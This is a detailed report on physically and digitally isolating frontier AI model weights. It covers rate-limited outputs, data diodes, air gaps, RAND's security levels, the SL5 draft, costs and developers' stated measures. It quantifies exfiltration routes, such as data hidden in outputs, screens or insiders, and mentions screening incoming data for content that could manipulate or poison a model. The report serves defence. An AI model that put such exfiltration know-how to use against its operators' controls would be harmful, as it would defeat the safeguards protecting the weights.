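Suppose removing the reasoning cuts output from one million tokens per second to 100,000, and compression cuts each remaining token from 16 bits to 4. The output is then 400 kilobits per second, and copying 2 terabytes takes 15 months instead of 12 days, but the smaller copy still takes only 29 days. These reductions help a lot but don't make a service of this size safe.

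An operator should also avoid sending out probabilities. Some services return the model's probability for every possible next token along with the chosen token. With 65,536 possible tokens and 16 bits per probability, that adds about a megabit to each token generated. At only 100 tokens per second, such a service could leak 2 terabytes in under two days.

If the operator can't reduce the output enough, checking it may help. A separate machine with the same weights and the same random numbers can recompute some of the answers, and a large mismatch with the originals suggests that someone has hidden data in them. Computers round numbers slightly differently, so a careful attacker could still hide a little data in those differences. If the check leaves only 1 percent of the output usable for hiding data, sending out the smaller copy would take ten weeks instead of 17 hours. The checking machine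 must run separately maintained software, or the same malicious code could corrupt both machines.

A tight limit also makes theft easier to notice. If legitimate answers use 90 percent of the limit, a thief who uses more than the remaining 10 percent delays those answers, and users will complain. If the limit is far above normal use, a thief can use the spare capacity without delaying anything.

### Researchers who need more than answers

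People who study a model's internals want to run their own programs on the weights and look at the numbers. Under RAND's SL3 benchmark, they can use a small set of functions that the security team has reviewed, run any program on a server with limited output, or work in an isolated room with no output limit.

Reviewing functions is hard because even one that returns a single weight per call can expose the weights if a program calls it a trillion times. RAND also warns that an engineer who can choose the loss function, the formula that scores the model's errors during training, can use the scores to extract the weights.

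For the server with a limited output, RAND suggests a quota of 1 gigabyte a month for each approved researcher and a hard limit on the number of accounts, such as 50. One dishonest researcher would need over ten years to take out 125 gigabytes, but someone who controlled all 50 accounts could do it in two and a half months. Together, the accounts could export 600 gigabytes a year, which is 30 percent of a 2-terabyte model. RAND's example of a total limit is 1 percent a year. The quotas therefore limit what an individual insider can take, but the operator still needs a lower limit on the whole server in case an attacker takes over the account system.

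### Building the limit into hardware

An intruder with an administrator's rights can change a limit that exists only in software. At SL4, RAND wants the limit in hardware, for example in the form of slow cables, and wants every connection to the outside to go through simple, specialized chips that can't run arbitrary programs. A limiter of this kind could work as follows:

1. The operator routes every outgoing line through one device, including the lines for logs and building systems.
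2. The device stores outgoing data in a small buffer.
3. A clock circuit releases a fixed number of bits per second, whatever the computers on either side request.
4. A counter adds up the total and closes the line when it reaches the monthly allowance.
5. To change the rate or reset the counter, two people have to open a locked and sealed box.

The simplest way to limit how fast data can leave is to use a slow line. The slowest Ethernet standard in wide use runs at 10 megabits per second, which could still carry the full 2-terabyte model out in 18.5 days. A serial line at 9,600 bits per second would take 53 years for the full model and 3.3 years for the smaller copy. Serial equipment is cheap and simple to inspect, but a line at that speed carries only 600 tokens per second, which is very little for a modern model.

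The draft reprints NIST's requirement to test the barrier against exfiltration, the unauthorized removal of data. RAND describes two tests. In one, software inside the protected area continually tries to copy itself to the internet. In the other, a team looks for creative ways to get data out. The tests should include building systems, because a new thermostat with its own wireless connection would bypass the limiter.

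No practical limit on outgoing data protects keys or research ideas, because they are too small. A 256-bit key crosses even the 9,600-bit-per-second line in less than 0.03 seconds.

### How a data diode works

A data diode is a device that physically allows data to pass in only one direction. In the common optical design, a glass fiber connects a light source on the sending side to a detector on the receiving side. No software error can reverse the flow, because the receiving side has no light source and the sending side has no detector.

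Ordinary network programs expect the receiver to confirm what it gets, so a diode needs a computer on each side to take over the conversation:

1. The sending computer accepts a file, confirms it to the program that sent it, and cuts it into numbered blocks.
2. It adds a checksum to each block, and some extra blocks from which the other side can rebuild lost ones.
3. The light source transmits the blocks at a fixed rate.
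4. The receiving computer verifies the checksums, rebuilds what is missing and passes on the complete file.

The sender gets no confirmation that the file arrived. If the link loses one block in 1,000, a 2-terabyte file of two million blocks will lose about 2,000 blocks when sent once and about two when sent twice. The extra blocks in step 2 achieve the same reliability with much less data than a second full copy.

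A data diode's direction determines what it protects. An inward diode lets training data and updates into the enclave and prevents the weights from leaving through that link. If the diode points outward, attackers can't use the link to send commands in, but the weights can leave at the link's full speed. At 10 gigabits per second, 2 terabytes would take about 27 minutes. An outward diode therefore also needs a limit on output.

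RAND recommends outward data diodes for monitoring logs. The protected machines send each entry to a separate network with no other connections, so an intruder who later takes over those machines can't delete the evidence. Log entries still count as outgoing data, and a corrupt log administrator could collect whatever malicious software writes to them.

A firewall that allows only incoming files is a weaker substitute for a one-way link because it has to let confirmations back out. These typically amount to about 2 percent of the incoming traffic, or roughly 20 megabits per second on a 1-gigabit link. If an attacker could hide data in the confirmations, that would be enough to carry out 2 terabytes in about nine days.

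### What still crosses an air gap

An isolated network still needs new software, training data and spare parts, and people still walk in and out. Attackers have used these routes. Stuxnet, the malicious program that damaged uranium centrifuges at Natanz in Iran, reached machines that were not connected to the internet. RAND cites press reports that the operation set up several front companies and attacked five suppliers to get one mechanic into the plant, where the mechanic allegedly plugged in a USB device. RAND also notes several cases of infected USB sticks at American nuclear power plants.

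An air gap protects better against theft than against this kind of sabotage, which doesn't require sending data out. Owners who fear sabotage have to inspect whatever they bring into the isolated system.

Thiergart and colleagues require the organization to receive all external data in a staging area that is physically separate from the internal systems. The rule covers training data, prompts, code, configuration files, images, audio and video. Software screens everything for malicious content, including text that could manipulate an AI model or secretly teach it bad behavior. Data that passes can move on, and people review all or a sample of what the software quarantines.

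People can't check all the data themselves. RAND mentions a rumor that GPT-4's training data came to more than 10 terabytes. One person reading 100 bits per second would need about 25,000 years to read that much. If screening software flags one part in 100,000, reading the flagged data takes about 2,200 hours, a little more than a year's work for one employee. The reviewers then see only what the software flags, and Thiergart and colleagues admit that the best available detection is not good enough against sophisticated adversaries. They ask the organization to record which version of the detector screened which data so that it can scan old data again when detection improves.

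Software updates force the operator to choose between two risks. Waiting several weeks to inspect an update leaves known flaws unpatched, though attackers have difficulty reaching them from outside. Installing it quickly could bring in something worse. Repairs raise the same problem, and RAND's SL5 benchmark prohibits connecting any outside device to the isolated network, even to fix a critical failure in a running service.

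People can remove very little data by memorizing it. A 2-terabyte model printed as hexadecimal digits, at 1,500 bytes a page, would fill 1.3 billion pages. But a 256-bit key is only 64 hexadecimal digits, which someone could memorize in an afternoon.

Screens are a bigger risk than paper. If a display inside the enclave shows a million bits in each image and changes ten times a second, a hidden camera could record 2 terabytes in 18.5 days. RAND's isolated room for researchers depends on keeping such devices out, which RAND expects to get harder as electronics get smaller. Placing the screens outside the enclave is safer because the output limit slows the data before it reaches them. The SL5 draft moves toward this by banning interactive coding inside Weight Enclaves.

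### RAND's secure inference data center

In 2024, RAND thought that an internet-connected system built with off-the-shelf products and standard practice couldn't withstand a determined state. For models in production, its SL5 benchmark relied on an HSM-like device that didn't exist yet. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (August 2026) proposes a facility that could fill this gap using proven technologies.

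A secure inference data center is an SL5 facility built specifically for inference, which means running a trained model. It is meant to protect the confidentiality and integrity of the weights, the algorithms and the data users exchange with the model. The proposed architecture has three main elements.

The first is rigorous partitioning, which means dividing the system into separate parts, or realms, so that an attacker who takes over one doesn't automatically control the others. The part that deals with users, for example, doesn't need to hold any weights.

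Each data diode carries data between the realms in only one direction. Inference needs at least one path in for requests and one path out for answers. A pair of opposite diodes allows this two-way communication, and the designers can give each path its own format, speed and checks. With an ordinary network cable, they would have to trust the software at both ends to control traffic in each direction.

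Formally verified protocols govern what the realms may send each other. Formal verification means proving mathematically that a design has a certain property for every possible input. Testing can't do this because even a 64-byte message has about 10¹⁵⁴ possible values, too many to try. A proof could show, for instance, that no request can make the inner realm send a message longer than the permitted length.

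RAND calls its method "concept-to-circuit". Engineers start from the security goals and carry them through to the design of the electronics, using as few features as possible and applying formal methods to the most important parts. Simplicity matters because proofs become much harder as a system grows, and it is rarely practical to prove anything useful about a full operating system with millions of lines of code.

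A request to a facility of this kind might travel as follows:

1. The outer realm receives the request, identifies the user and reduces the request to plain text in a fixed format.
2. An inward diode carries the text to the inner realm, where simple hardware rejects anything in the wrong format.
3. The accelerators run the model with software that nobody can change from outside.
4. The inner realm reduces the answer to plain text and fills it up to a standard length, so that the length reveals nothing.
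5. A rate-limited outward diode carries the answer to the outer realm, which sends it to the user.

Even with these proofs, a correctly formatted answer can contain hidden data in its choice of words, so the facility would also need a low output rate or a check on the answers. The proofs also cover only the design, and a factory could build something slightly different, so someone has to compare the finished chips with the verified design.

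RAND acknowledges that these data centers don't suit most AI services, because their connectivity is limited, their software is fixed and few people may enter. It recommends them for national security, emergency response and pilot projects.

The recommended uses suit output limits well because they produce little data. If 1,000 officials each ask 20 questions a day and receive 500 tokens per answer, the facility sends out 20 megabytes a day, or 7.3 gigabytes a year. At that rate, copying a 2-terabyte model would take over 270 years. The million-token service in the earlier example sends out more than 8,000 times as much data.

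Fixed software removes a major way in for attackers, but it also keeps the operator from quickly repairing a flaw or installing a better model. An owner who replaces models every few months would have to repeat much of the checking each time. Restricted access similarly makes it harder to repair broken hardware quickly. Emergency services in particular need the system to work during a crisis, when technicians may have trouble reaching the site, so the facility would need plenty of spare accelerators already installed.

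RAND's claim that stakeholders can build such a facility today seems to conflict with its 2024 judgment that SL5 was not yet possible. The new design's narrower task probably explains much of the difference, since it leaves out training and most research, which need flexible software and far more traffic. The claim is also untested. RAND recommends starting work on detailed designs and prototypes now, and a red team should attack a prototype before anyone relies on it for a frontier model.

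### Links between sites

Thiergart and colleagues require at least two encryptors from different suppliers on every link between the SL5 Network's facilities. The first encrypts the data and the second encrypts the result. Two more at the other end remove the layers in reverse order. This follows the US National Security Agency's "Rule of Two".

If an attacker has a 1 percent chance of breaking each of two suppliers' products, and those chances are independent, the chance of breaking both is 0.01 percent. Real products are less independent, because two suppliers may buy the same chip or use the same open-source code. The draft defines different suppliers as different manufacturers or companies, so buyers should also check whether the products share components.

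More encryptors also mean more failures. If each of the four devices on a link is out of service 0.1 percent of the time, the link is down for about 35 hours a year, compared with 17.5 hours for a single pair. The devices should fail closed, so that a broken one blocks all traffic instead of passing it unencrypted. A second, parallel chain of four would cut the expected outage to under ten minutes a year if the failures were independent. The draft lists how to design such backups as an open question.

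Encrypting a link between sites doesn't stop an attacker who controls a computer at either end, because that computer sends or receives the data in readable form. These links therefore need output limits at the enclaves as well as encryptors at the facilities' edges.

The draft also requires a protected distribution system, a cable route in hardened conduit with alarms that detect tampering. US rules for secret facilities require this only for unencrypted traffic, but Thiergart and colleagues require it for all Weight Enclave traffic that leaves a Red Zone, even when encrypted. This is presumably because someone who reaches the cable could cut it, or could record the traffic and decrypt it years later if the encryption turns out to be weak.

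A company can easily build and patrol a hardened conduit between two buildings on a campus, but a 1,000-kilometer conduit would cross land that the company doesn't own and can't watch. The draft's overview presents protected routes as a measure for nearby connections, but the detailed rule makes no exception for distance. If the rule applies literally, an office in another city could receive almost no output from a Weight Enclave. The next version should clarify whether the rule covers long-distance connections.

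### Training across several sites

The draft confines each Weight Enclave to a single facility and allows no direct network link between enclaves, which makes conventional training across sites practically impossible. After each training step, every site must receive the combined update to the weights. For a model with a trillion parameters at two bytes each, the update is 2 terabytes, as large as the model itself. If a step takes 10 seconds, a link between sites would have to carry 1.6 terabits per second.

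Some methods let each site train separately for hundreds of steps before exchanging updates. With an exchange every 500 steps and 4 bits per parameter, the required rate falls to 800 megabits per second. That is still about 30,000 times the rate RAND's 5 percent limit allows. Better compression would reduce the required rate, but it would also help a thief, so the operator would have to lower the limit too. A thief who knows the starting weights and sees every update can calculate the final weights, so the updates need the same protection as the model.

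Small updates are an exception. The weights that LoRA adds to a model might have a billion parameters and take up 2 gigabytes, which could cross in about a week under the 5 percent limit. A company could therefore adapt a model at one site and use the result at another without a courier, if both sites already have the original model.

Even if the Task Force later decides that encrypted links are safe enough, the equipment will be expensive. A connection between two sites that carries 1.6 terabits per second would need 16 parallel lines of 100 gigabits per second each, and with four encryptors on every line, it would need 64 encryptors. Until the Task Force makes that decision, a company that follows the draft has to find enough power, land and cooling for a whole training run in one place, or accept a slower run on fewer machines.

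## What stronger separation costs and who has adopted it

Few figures have been published for the cost of isolating a frontier AI system. Nevo estimates that full-scale SL5 facilities would require tens of billions of dollars, and proposes that the US government own them and run them with private partners, as it does many of its national laboratories. The estimate doesn't show how much of the money would pay for security, and even ordinary AI data centers are expensive. In August 2025 Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, put the price of one gigawatt of capacity at $50 billion to $60 billion, including chips. At that price, an ordinary 400-megawatt site would cost at least $20 billion.

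### Construction and the price of the machines

Ordinary prices allow a rough estimate of the extra cost. Only the first figure below comes from a public statement about AI data centers, and the others are assumptions that could easily be wrong by a factor of two.

| Item | Price | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| AI data center capacity | $50 million per megawatt, or $6 million for a 120-kilowatt rack | Lower end of Huang's range |
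| Room built to SCIF rules, with radio shielding | $10,000 per square meter on top of an ordinary hall | Assumption; US builders commonly quote from a few hundred to about a thousand dollars per square foot for SCIFs |
| Shielded cabinet for one rack | $100,000 | Assumption; most shielded cabinets are meant for racks with far less heat |
| Employee with the highest internal clearance | $200,000 a year | Assumption, including benefits and vetting |
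| Guard | $100,000 a year | Assumption, including benefits and training |

A training cluster of 1,000 racks has 72,000 accelerators, draws 120 megawatts and costs about $6 billion at these prices. If each rack needs 10 square meters of floor, including aisles and entrances, building the hall to SCIF rules adds $100 million, or 1.7 percent, to the cost. If the work cost three times as much, it would add 5 percent. Shielded cabinets for all the racks would cost another $100 million.

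The SCIF work is a larger share of the cost for a landlord who provides only the building, power and cooling. Those cost very roughly $12 million per megawatt, and the SCIF work adds about 7 percent. A developer that rents its data centers may therefore have to pay for the security work or sign a long lease before the landlord agrees to build it.

Delay can cost as much as construction. If the machines last five years, the cluster costs $1.2 billion a year, or about $137,000 an hour, whether or not it is running. If a failed shielding test delays the opening by a month while the racks sit in crates, the company loses $100 million of machine time, as much as it paid for the room.

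### Keeping two people in the room

Staffing a post with two people around the clock takes 336 person-hours a week, or 9.3 people working 36 hours each. At $200,000 a year per person, the post costs about $1.9 million a year.

The cost of the post doesn't depend on the size of the room. Over five years it adds about 16 percent to the price of a small service with 10 racks, but less than 0.2 percent to the price of the 1,000-rack cluster. But two people can't watch the cluster's 10,000-square-meter hall. If the operator divides the hall into ten rooms and keeps a pair in each, it needs 93 people and almost $19 million a year. The operator could afford that, at 1.6 percent of the cluster's yearly cost, but it may struggle to find 93 people it trusts enough. It would more likely lock and alarm the empty rooms and send pairs in only for repairs.

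### Repairs and idle racks

Large clusters break down often. Meta reported that its Llama 3 training run on 16,384 accelerators stopped unexpectedly 419 times in 54 days, and it attributed about 78 percent of those stops to confirmed or suspected hardware faults. At the same rate per accelerator, a cluster with 72,000 accelerators would have about 27 hardware stops a day. The July 2026 NIST draft similarly describes hardware failures in AI data centers as daily and sometimes hourly events. Meta's figures are from 2024 and an earlier generation of accelerators, so newer racks may fail more or less often.

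Restarting or resetting a machine fixes many of these faults. If about half of the faults need a technician, each rack needs roughly five repairs a year, the rate assumed earlier for escorted visits. At that rate, 1,000 racks require twelve escorts, who cost $2.4 million a year.

Waiting for repairs costs more than the escorts. Suppose a repair takes 4 hours in an ordinary data center but 24 at the secure site, because the replacement part must be inspected and a cleared pair must be available. If each rack needs five repairs a year, the extra 20 hours per repair add up to 100 hours, or 1.1 percent of the rack's time. On average, about 11 more racks would be out of service at any moment, so the operator would have to buy 11 more, for $68 million, to do the same amount of work. The loss is much smaller if a repair affects only one tray and the rest of the rack can keep working until the technician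 arrives.

A fault that stops the entire training run is worse, and NIST warns that a single failed machine can halt a run that has been going for weeks. One hour of a stopped cluster costs as much as almost four weeks of the two-person post. Meta avoided most of this loss with software that restarted the run automatically, and reported more than 90 percent effective training time. NIST describes newer methods in which the surviving machines repeat only the lost part of a training step. These methods work just as well in a locked room, provided it has spare machines to take over.

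The operator can also shorten the wait by keeping inspected spare parts in the room and training its own cleared staff to install them, so that most repairs don't involve a visitor. Both steps cost little compared with leaving 11 racks idle.

### Research next to the weights

Slower research could easily be the largest drawback of stronger separation, though it doesn't appear in a construction budget. Thiergart and colleagues ban interactive coding inside Weight Enclaves and require all code to pass tests and be signed before it runs there. Most programmers find faults through interactive coding, which means typing a command, looking at the result and trying something else.

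An engineer might need ten attempts to fix a fault that appears only when the model runs at full size. The attempts take less than two hours at ten minutes each, but two weeks if each has to wait a working day for review. If the whole cluster sits idle for those two weeks, the company loses $46 million of machine time. Most companies would instead go back to the last working version or keep reviewers on duty at night, and the reviewers would be under great pressure to approve whatever gets the cluster running.

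Slow updates have a smaller, steadier cost. A new version of the training software that makes the cluster 2 percent faster is worth $24 million a year, so delaying it two months for review costs $4 million.

The loss is smaller in the rest of the SL5 Network, where researchers can build prototypes quickly and AI models can run experiments in confined environments with code that hasn't passed the full human review. Researchers who study a model's internals lose the most, because they have to work on the weights directly and often use the last result to decide what to look at next. They can develop their methods on a smaller, unprotected model first, but not if they are studying a behavior that only the largest model shows.

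A year before the draft's latest update, its first author gave a talk, *Security* (Thiergart, 2025), in which she argued that the extreme compartmentalization usual in US government programs would bring "prohibitive productivity costs", that government clearances take too long, and that companies can't replace their many foreign engineers. She also thought it would be extremely hard to get leading engineers to move to remote data center sites. The draft's secure offices in cities are one way to avoid such a move. At the assumed price, building an office to SCIF rules for 200 people, with 10 square meters each, adds about $20 million, which is cheap if it keeps even a few important researchers from leaving.

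No one has published a measurement of how much such rules slow AI research. If they reduced the useful work of the 1,000-rack cluster by 10 percent, the loss would be $120 million a year. The two-person post, the repair escorts and the 62 guards needed for 12 posts at the site would together cost about $10 million. An operator estimating the cost of separation should therefore measure how much time its researchers lose before debating how thick the walls should be.

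### How many people may reach the weights

The experts RAND interviewed disagreed about whether the number of people authorized to access the weights has to fall to the low tens. If each person has the 1-in-1,000 yearly chance of being recruited assumed earlier, the chance that a foreign intelligence service recruits at least one of them in a given year is about 3 percent for 30 people and 63 percent for 1,000. The real chances are unknown and vary from person to person, since a service will concentrate on people with debts, grievances or relatives abroad, but a smaller group is easier to vet and watch.

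Experts who consider such a limit unworkable can point to the staffing numbers. At the 1,000-rack site, the two-person post and the repair escorts take about 22 people. A limit of 30 would leave about eight for everything else, including training runs, backups and key management. A site ten times as large would need about 120 escorts, who alone would exceed the limit.

Much of the disagreement depends on what counts as access. An escort who stands next to a rack after the operator has erased its keys and memory can't copy the model. A researcher who can only query the model through a limited connection can't copy it quickly. Someone who can run any program they choose on the system that holds the weights can copy all of them. RAND thinks restricted interfaces can greatly ease the conflict between security and productivity. With good ones, hundreds of people could work with a model that only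 a few dozen could copy.

This compromise doesn't help a company whose researchers need to run new programs beside the weights every day. It also moves some of the trust to the people who build and review the interfaces, and an attacker would then try to recruit one of them.

### Whether the protection is worth its price

Researchers who call strong separation necessary mostly argue that AI systems are becoming critical to national security and that the preparations take years. Nevo wants the government to develop the tools for SL5 now, even if companies don't use all of them right away, so that the country can use them when it needs to. Thiergart makes a similar case and adds that the risk of sabotage is a reason to protect models even if a rival state has caught up.

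RAND's experts disagreed most about the SL4 and SL5 measures that they expected to hurt productivity, collaboration and company culture. They agreed more about which measures to include than about which ones improve security most, so a company can't easily tell which it could drop. That uncertainty is a good reason for a company with a limited budget to start with the cheap measures.

Some security practitioners agree with the most pessimistic of RAND's experts that no defense would protect a file from the most capable states, at least if a company uses the file every day. They also doubt that a developer would accept full isolation or strict limits on its suppliers. They expect companies to install something weaker and call it equivalent.

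The first doubt is hard to refute because the evidence about top state operations is mostly secret. But it isn't a strong reason to do nothing, because a state can run only a few operations of that size at once and most attackers are weaker. Thiergart claims only that even an imperfect defense can make an attack much more expensive.

The second doubt seems more serious, because the developer pays for the protection while others share the benefit. For the 1,000-rack cluster, construction, staff and slower repairs cost about $44 million a year, not counting lost research. If a theft would cost the developer $2 billion in lost business, the protection pays for itself when it lowers the yearly chance of a theft by 2.2 percentage points. If the theft would also do $100 billion of harm to everyone else, a reduction of about 0.04 percentage points is enough to justify the expense for society as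 a whole. If the protection also slows research by 10 percent, the developer needs a reduction of more than 8 points, which few security teams could promise.

For this reason, Nevo and IAPS expect private companies to spend too little on security. Nevo adds that a company falls behind its competitors if it alone pays for strong security. A rule that applied to every company would remove that disadvantage, at least within one country.

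Governments could also offset part of the cost. Thiergart suggests tying cheaper power, or exemptions from building regulations, to a company's security level. Electricity for a 120-megawatt cluster running all year costs about $63 million at $60 per megawatt-hour, so a 10 percent discount would roughly pay for the 62 guards. Faster permits could be worth far more, at $100 million for each month saved.

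### An archive, an inference service and a training cluster

The cost of separation depends heavily on what the operator does with the weights. The estimates below apply the same prices over five years to an archived copy, an inference service and a training cluster. The archived copy is on encrypted drives in a safe, in a 20-square-meter room with no permanent staff. The inference service has 10 racks and the training cluster has 1,000. A separate building has four guard posts if it holds the archived copy or the inference service, and 12 if it holds the training cluster.

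| Use | Rack | Room | Building, including the room |
|---|---|---|---|
| Archived copy | $20,000 | $200,000 | $11 million |
| Inference service, with machines and facility worth $60 million | $1.1 million (2 percent) | $10 million (17 percent) | $21 million (35 percent) |
| Training cluster, with machines and facility worth $6 billion | $112 million (2 percent) | $121 million (2 percent) | $152 million (3 percent) |

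These figures leave out land, the shell of a new building, idle machines and lost research. The rack column covers the safe or the shielded cabinets, plus two escorts for each repair.

For the archive and the inference service, most of the cost of a building is guards' wages, so an operator can avoid paying for a second set of guards by using a building that already has them. Keeping an archived copy in a room inside a bank vault or a laboratory, for example, would cost little more than the room itself. The inference service could share a two-person post with other protected systems on the same site, although everyone on that post could then reach more than one target.

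Moving the training cluster from rack-level to building-level isolation adds only $40 million, or 0.7 percent of the cluster's price. A cluster that large usually fills its own building anyway. The choice between the three levels therefore depends mostly on how each one disrupts the work.

| Use | Rack | Room | Building |
|---|---|---|---|
| Archived copy | Two people have to be present to open the safe | The same, plus a trip to the room | Restoring the model may wait for a courier |
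| Inference service | Each repair stops a tenth of the service | Repairs wait for cleared staff, and updates wait for inspection | The same, and fewer suitable sites close to users |
| Training cluster | 72,000 cable links pass through shielded cabinets, and many need maintenance | Training code needs review, and visitors need escorts | The same, and most researchers work far from the machines |

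All of this is manageable for an archived copy, because nobody needs it day to day. A delay of a few hours matters only after an accident, and the company can rehearse for that.

An inference service loses customers when it is slow or unavailable. In 2025 Thiergart considered it an open question whether inference could continue at SL5 at all. RAND's proposed secure inference data center would make it possible for a small group of users, but a public service would have to send out far more data than such a design allows.

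A training cluster can tolerate a short pause but not constant interference with its code. Strict rules may hardly matter during a training run in which the software changes little. But in the weeks before the run, when engineers change the software every hour, the same rules could cost more than the building.

### Converting a hall or building a new one

IAPS, which drew on 21 experts, concluded that building security in from the start is simpler and cheaper than adding it later, and is sometimes the only option. For an AI hall, the main reason is that the machines can't run during the conversion, because builders installing radio shielding have to get under, over and around the racks. If the 1,000 racks stand idle for six months, the company loses $600 million, six times the assumed cost of the room.

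If builders convert the hall in sections, closing 100 racks at a time for two months, the cost of lost machine time falls to $200 million, but the work stretches to 20 months. During that time, builders without clearances work beside machines that may hold the weights. The best time to convert is probably between hardware generations, when the operator is removing the racks anyway.

A new hall avoids the idle time but requires an early decision. The SL5 Task Force wants companies to be able to activate SL5 within six months of deciding to. No one could find land, build a hall and test its shielding that quickly, so a company would have to build the slow parts, such as shielded walls and mantraps, in advance. It could leave the cheaper but more disruptive rules, such as the two-person rule and code reviews, until a model needs them. For the example cluster, this option costs about $100 million,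 most of which is wasted if the company never needs SL5.

RAND generally recommends that companies complete one security level before paying for the next. It makes an exception for companies that have to reach several levels within a few years. They may need to begin slow projects for the higher level, such as construction, while still working on the lower one.

Nevo proposes that the government first study whether existing public and commercial sites are suitable for conversion. It would then build small pilot facilities that run models but don't train them, and build full-scale sites only after the pilots have worked. In an emergency, the pilots could also house models that turn out, after training, to be too dangerous to leave where they are. This order is sensible because a 10-rack pilot costs about 1 percent as much as the cluster and would show how long an escorted repair takes. However,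 a pilot that only runs models can't show how much the rules slow down people who train them.

### What the developers say they have in place

Developers have published more about their digital security than about their physical security. Anthropic has given one of the more detailed accounts. When it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it activated a security standard with more than 100 controls. These include requiring two people to approve access to model weights, limiting how fast data can leave the systems that hold them, and allowing only approved programs to run on employees' computers. Anthropic designed the standard mainly to protect against capable non-state attackers, and explicitly excluded sophisticated insiders and the most capable states from its scope.

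In 2024 OpenAI described similar measures for its research systems. Several people must approve access to stored weights, the storage has little exposure to the internet, and the research network can only send data to destinations on an approved list. OpenAI's delivery of o3 to Los Alamos shows that a frontier model can run inside a classified facility, but the laboratory operates that site.

Google describes six layers of physical security at its data centers, from the fence to the destruction of old drives, and says that fewer than 1 percent of its employees ever enter a data center. These measures apply to its data centers in general, and Google doesn't say whether Gemini's weights are separated further inside them.

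Nevo criticized the public commitments of Google DeepMind and OpenAI as too weak. For models that substantially increase someone's ability to cause mass casualties, DeepMind planned to reach only SL2, which doesn't cover organized cybercriminals or insiders. Its framework recommended higher levels, SL3 and SL4, for models that could speed up or automate AI research. OpenAI, according to Nevo, committed to no concrete security measures even for models that make biological or chemical terrorism significantly more likely. The criticism concerns frameworks from early 2025, which the companies may have changed since.

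In May 2025 Thiergart estimated that most frontier companies were finishing SL2 and working toward SL3, that the most advanced might have begun on parts of SL4, and that some were far behind. She also said that researchers at some companies still kept weights on their laptops. These were informal impressions from talking with many of the companies' security teams. If they were right, some companies could have improved their security more by removing weights from laptops than by adding any physical barrier.

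Security leaders from Anthropic and OpenAI, and a former security leader from Google DeepMind, contributed to the SL5 draft. Thiergart and colleagues note that these contributors don't necessarily endorse everything in it. None of the company statements described here claims SL5, or specifies whether the weights have their own rack, room or building. Companies have good reasons to keep such details from attackers, but customers and governments then have to take the physical protection on trust.

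### What the standards require so far

There is no official standard yet for isolating model weights. The Foundation for American Innovation compared widely used security standards with the needs of a single-owner data center that trains frontier models, and found that none of the most common ones was designed for that purpose. Operators therefore either treat the site as an ordinary data center or improvise their own rules, which outsiders can't easily compare or check.

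The foundation recommends starting from NIST's existing controls for high-impact systems and adding an overlay, a document that lists only what has to change for AI. Until a proper standard exists, it wants operators to take two measures, neither of which requires moving racks. They would treat checkpoint storage as a highly privileged system and give the strongest protection to the management network, from which an administrator can control every server.

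NIST's draft Special Publication 800-239 leaves the question of physical separation open. It divides an AI data center into four zones, for computing, storage, outside access and management, but these zones describe functions and needn't be separate rooms. The draft covers only the computing environment and leaves the site perimeter, the building, the power and cooling controls, the supply chain and the staff to a related effort. One of its few remarks relevant to isolation is that some high-security sites can limit the rate of data through their gateways. The public could comment until September 25, 2026, so the final text may differ.

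Other documents are on the way. The program NIST (2026) published for a workshop on July 22 and 23 lists presentations on a security framework from its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an SL3 standard from RAND and two overlays from the SL5 Task Force. The program gives only titles and speakers, so it doesn't show what the documents will require.

| Work | Status | Bearing on physical separation |
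|---|---|---|
| NIST's Special Publication 800-239 | Draft, July 2026 | Leaves buildings and staff to a related effort |
| CAISI's framework for AI data center security | Presented in July 2026 | Probably part of the wider NIST effort, since its presenter is also an author of the NIST draft |
| RAND's SL3 standard | Presented in July 2026 | RAND's 2024 benchmark for SL3 requires guards or locks, sweeps and dedicated machines, but no separate building |
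| SL5 overlay | Version 0.1, March 2026; updated in June | Requires Red Zones and leaves the choice of rack, room or building open |
| AI705, an overlay on the SCIF rules | Presented in July 2026 | Its title covers secure work areas and protection against leaking signals |

AI705 seems the most likely source of an answer about rooms, since the SL5 draft suggests that the SCIF rules need a supplement for AI data centers. RAND's SL3 standard may matter sooner, because more companies are close to that level. IAPS similarly recommends writing a standard in phases, starting with the best current practice and later adding protection against the most capable states.

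Phases make a standard easier to adopt, but they suit software better than buildings. A company that builds a hall to the first phase in 2027 may find a few years later that the next phase requires shielding under the floor. The first version should therefore list the features that are expensive to add later, even if it doesn't yet require them.
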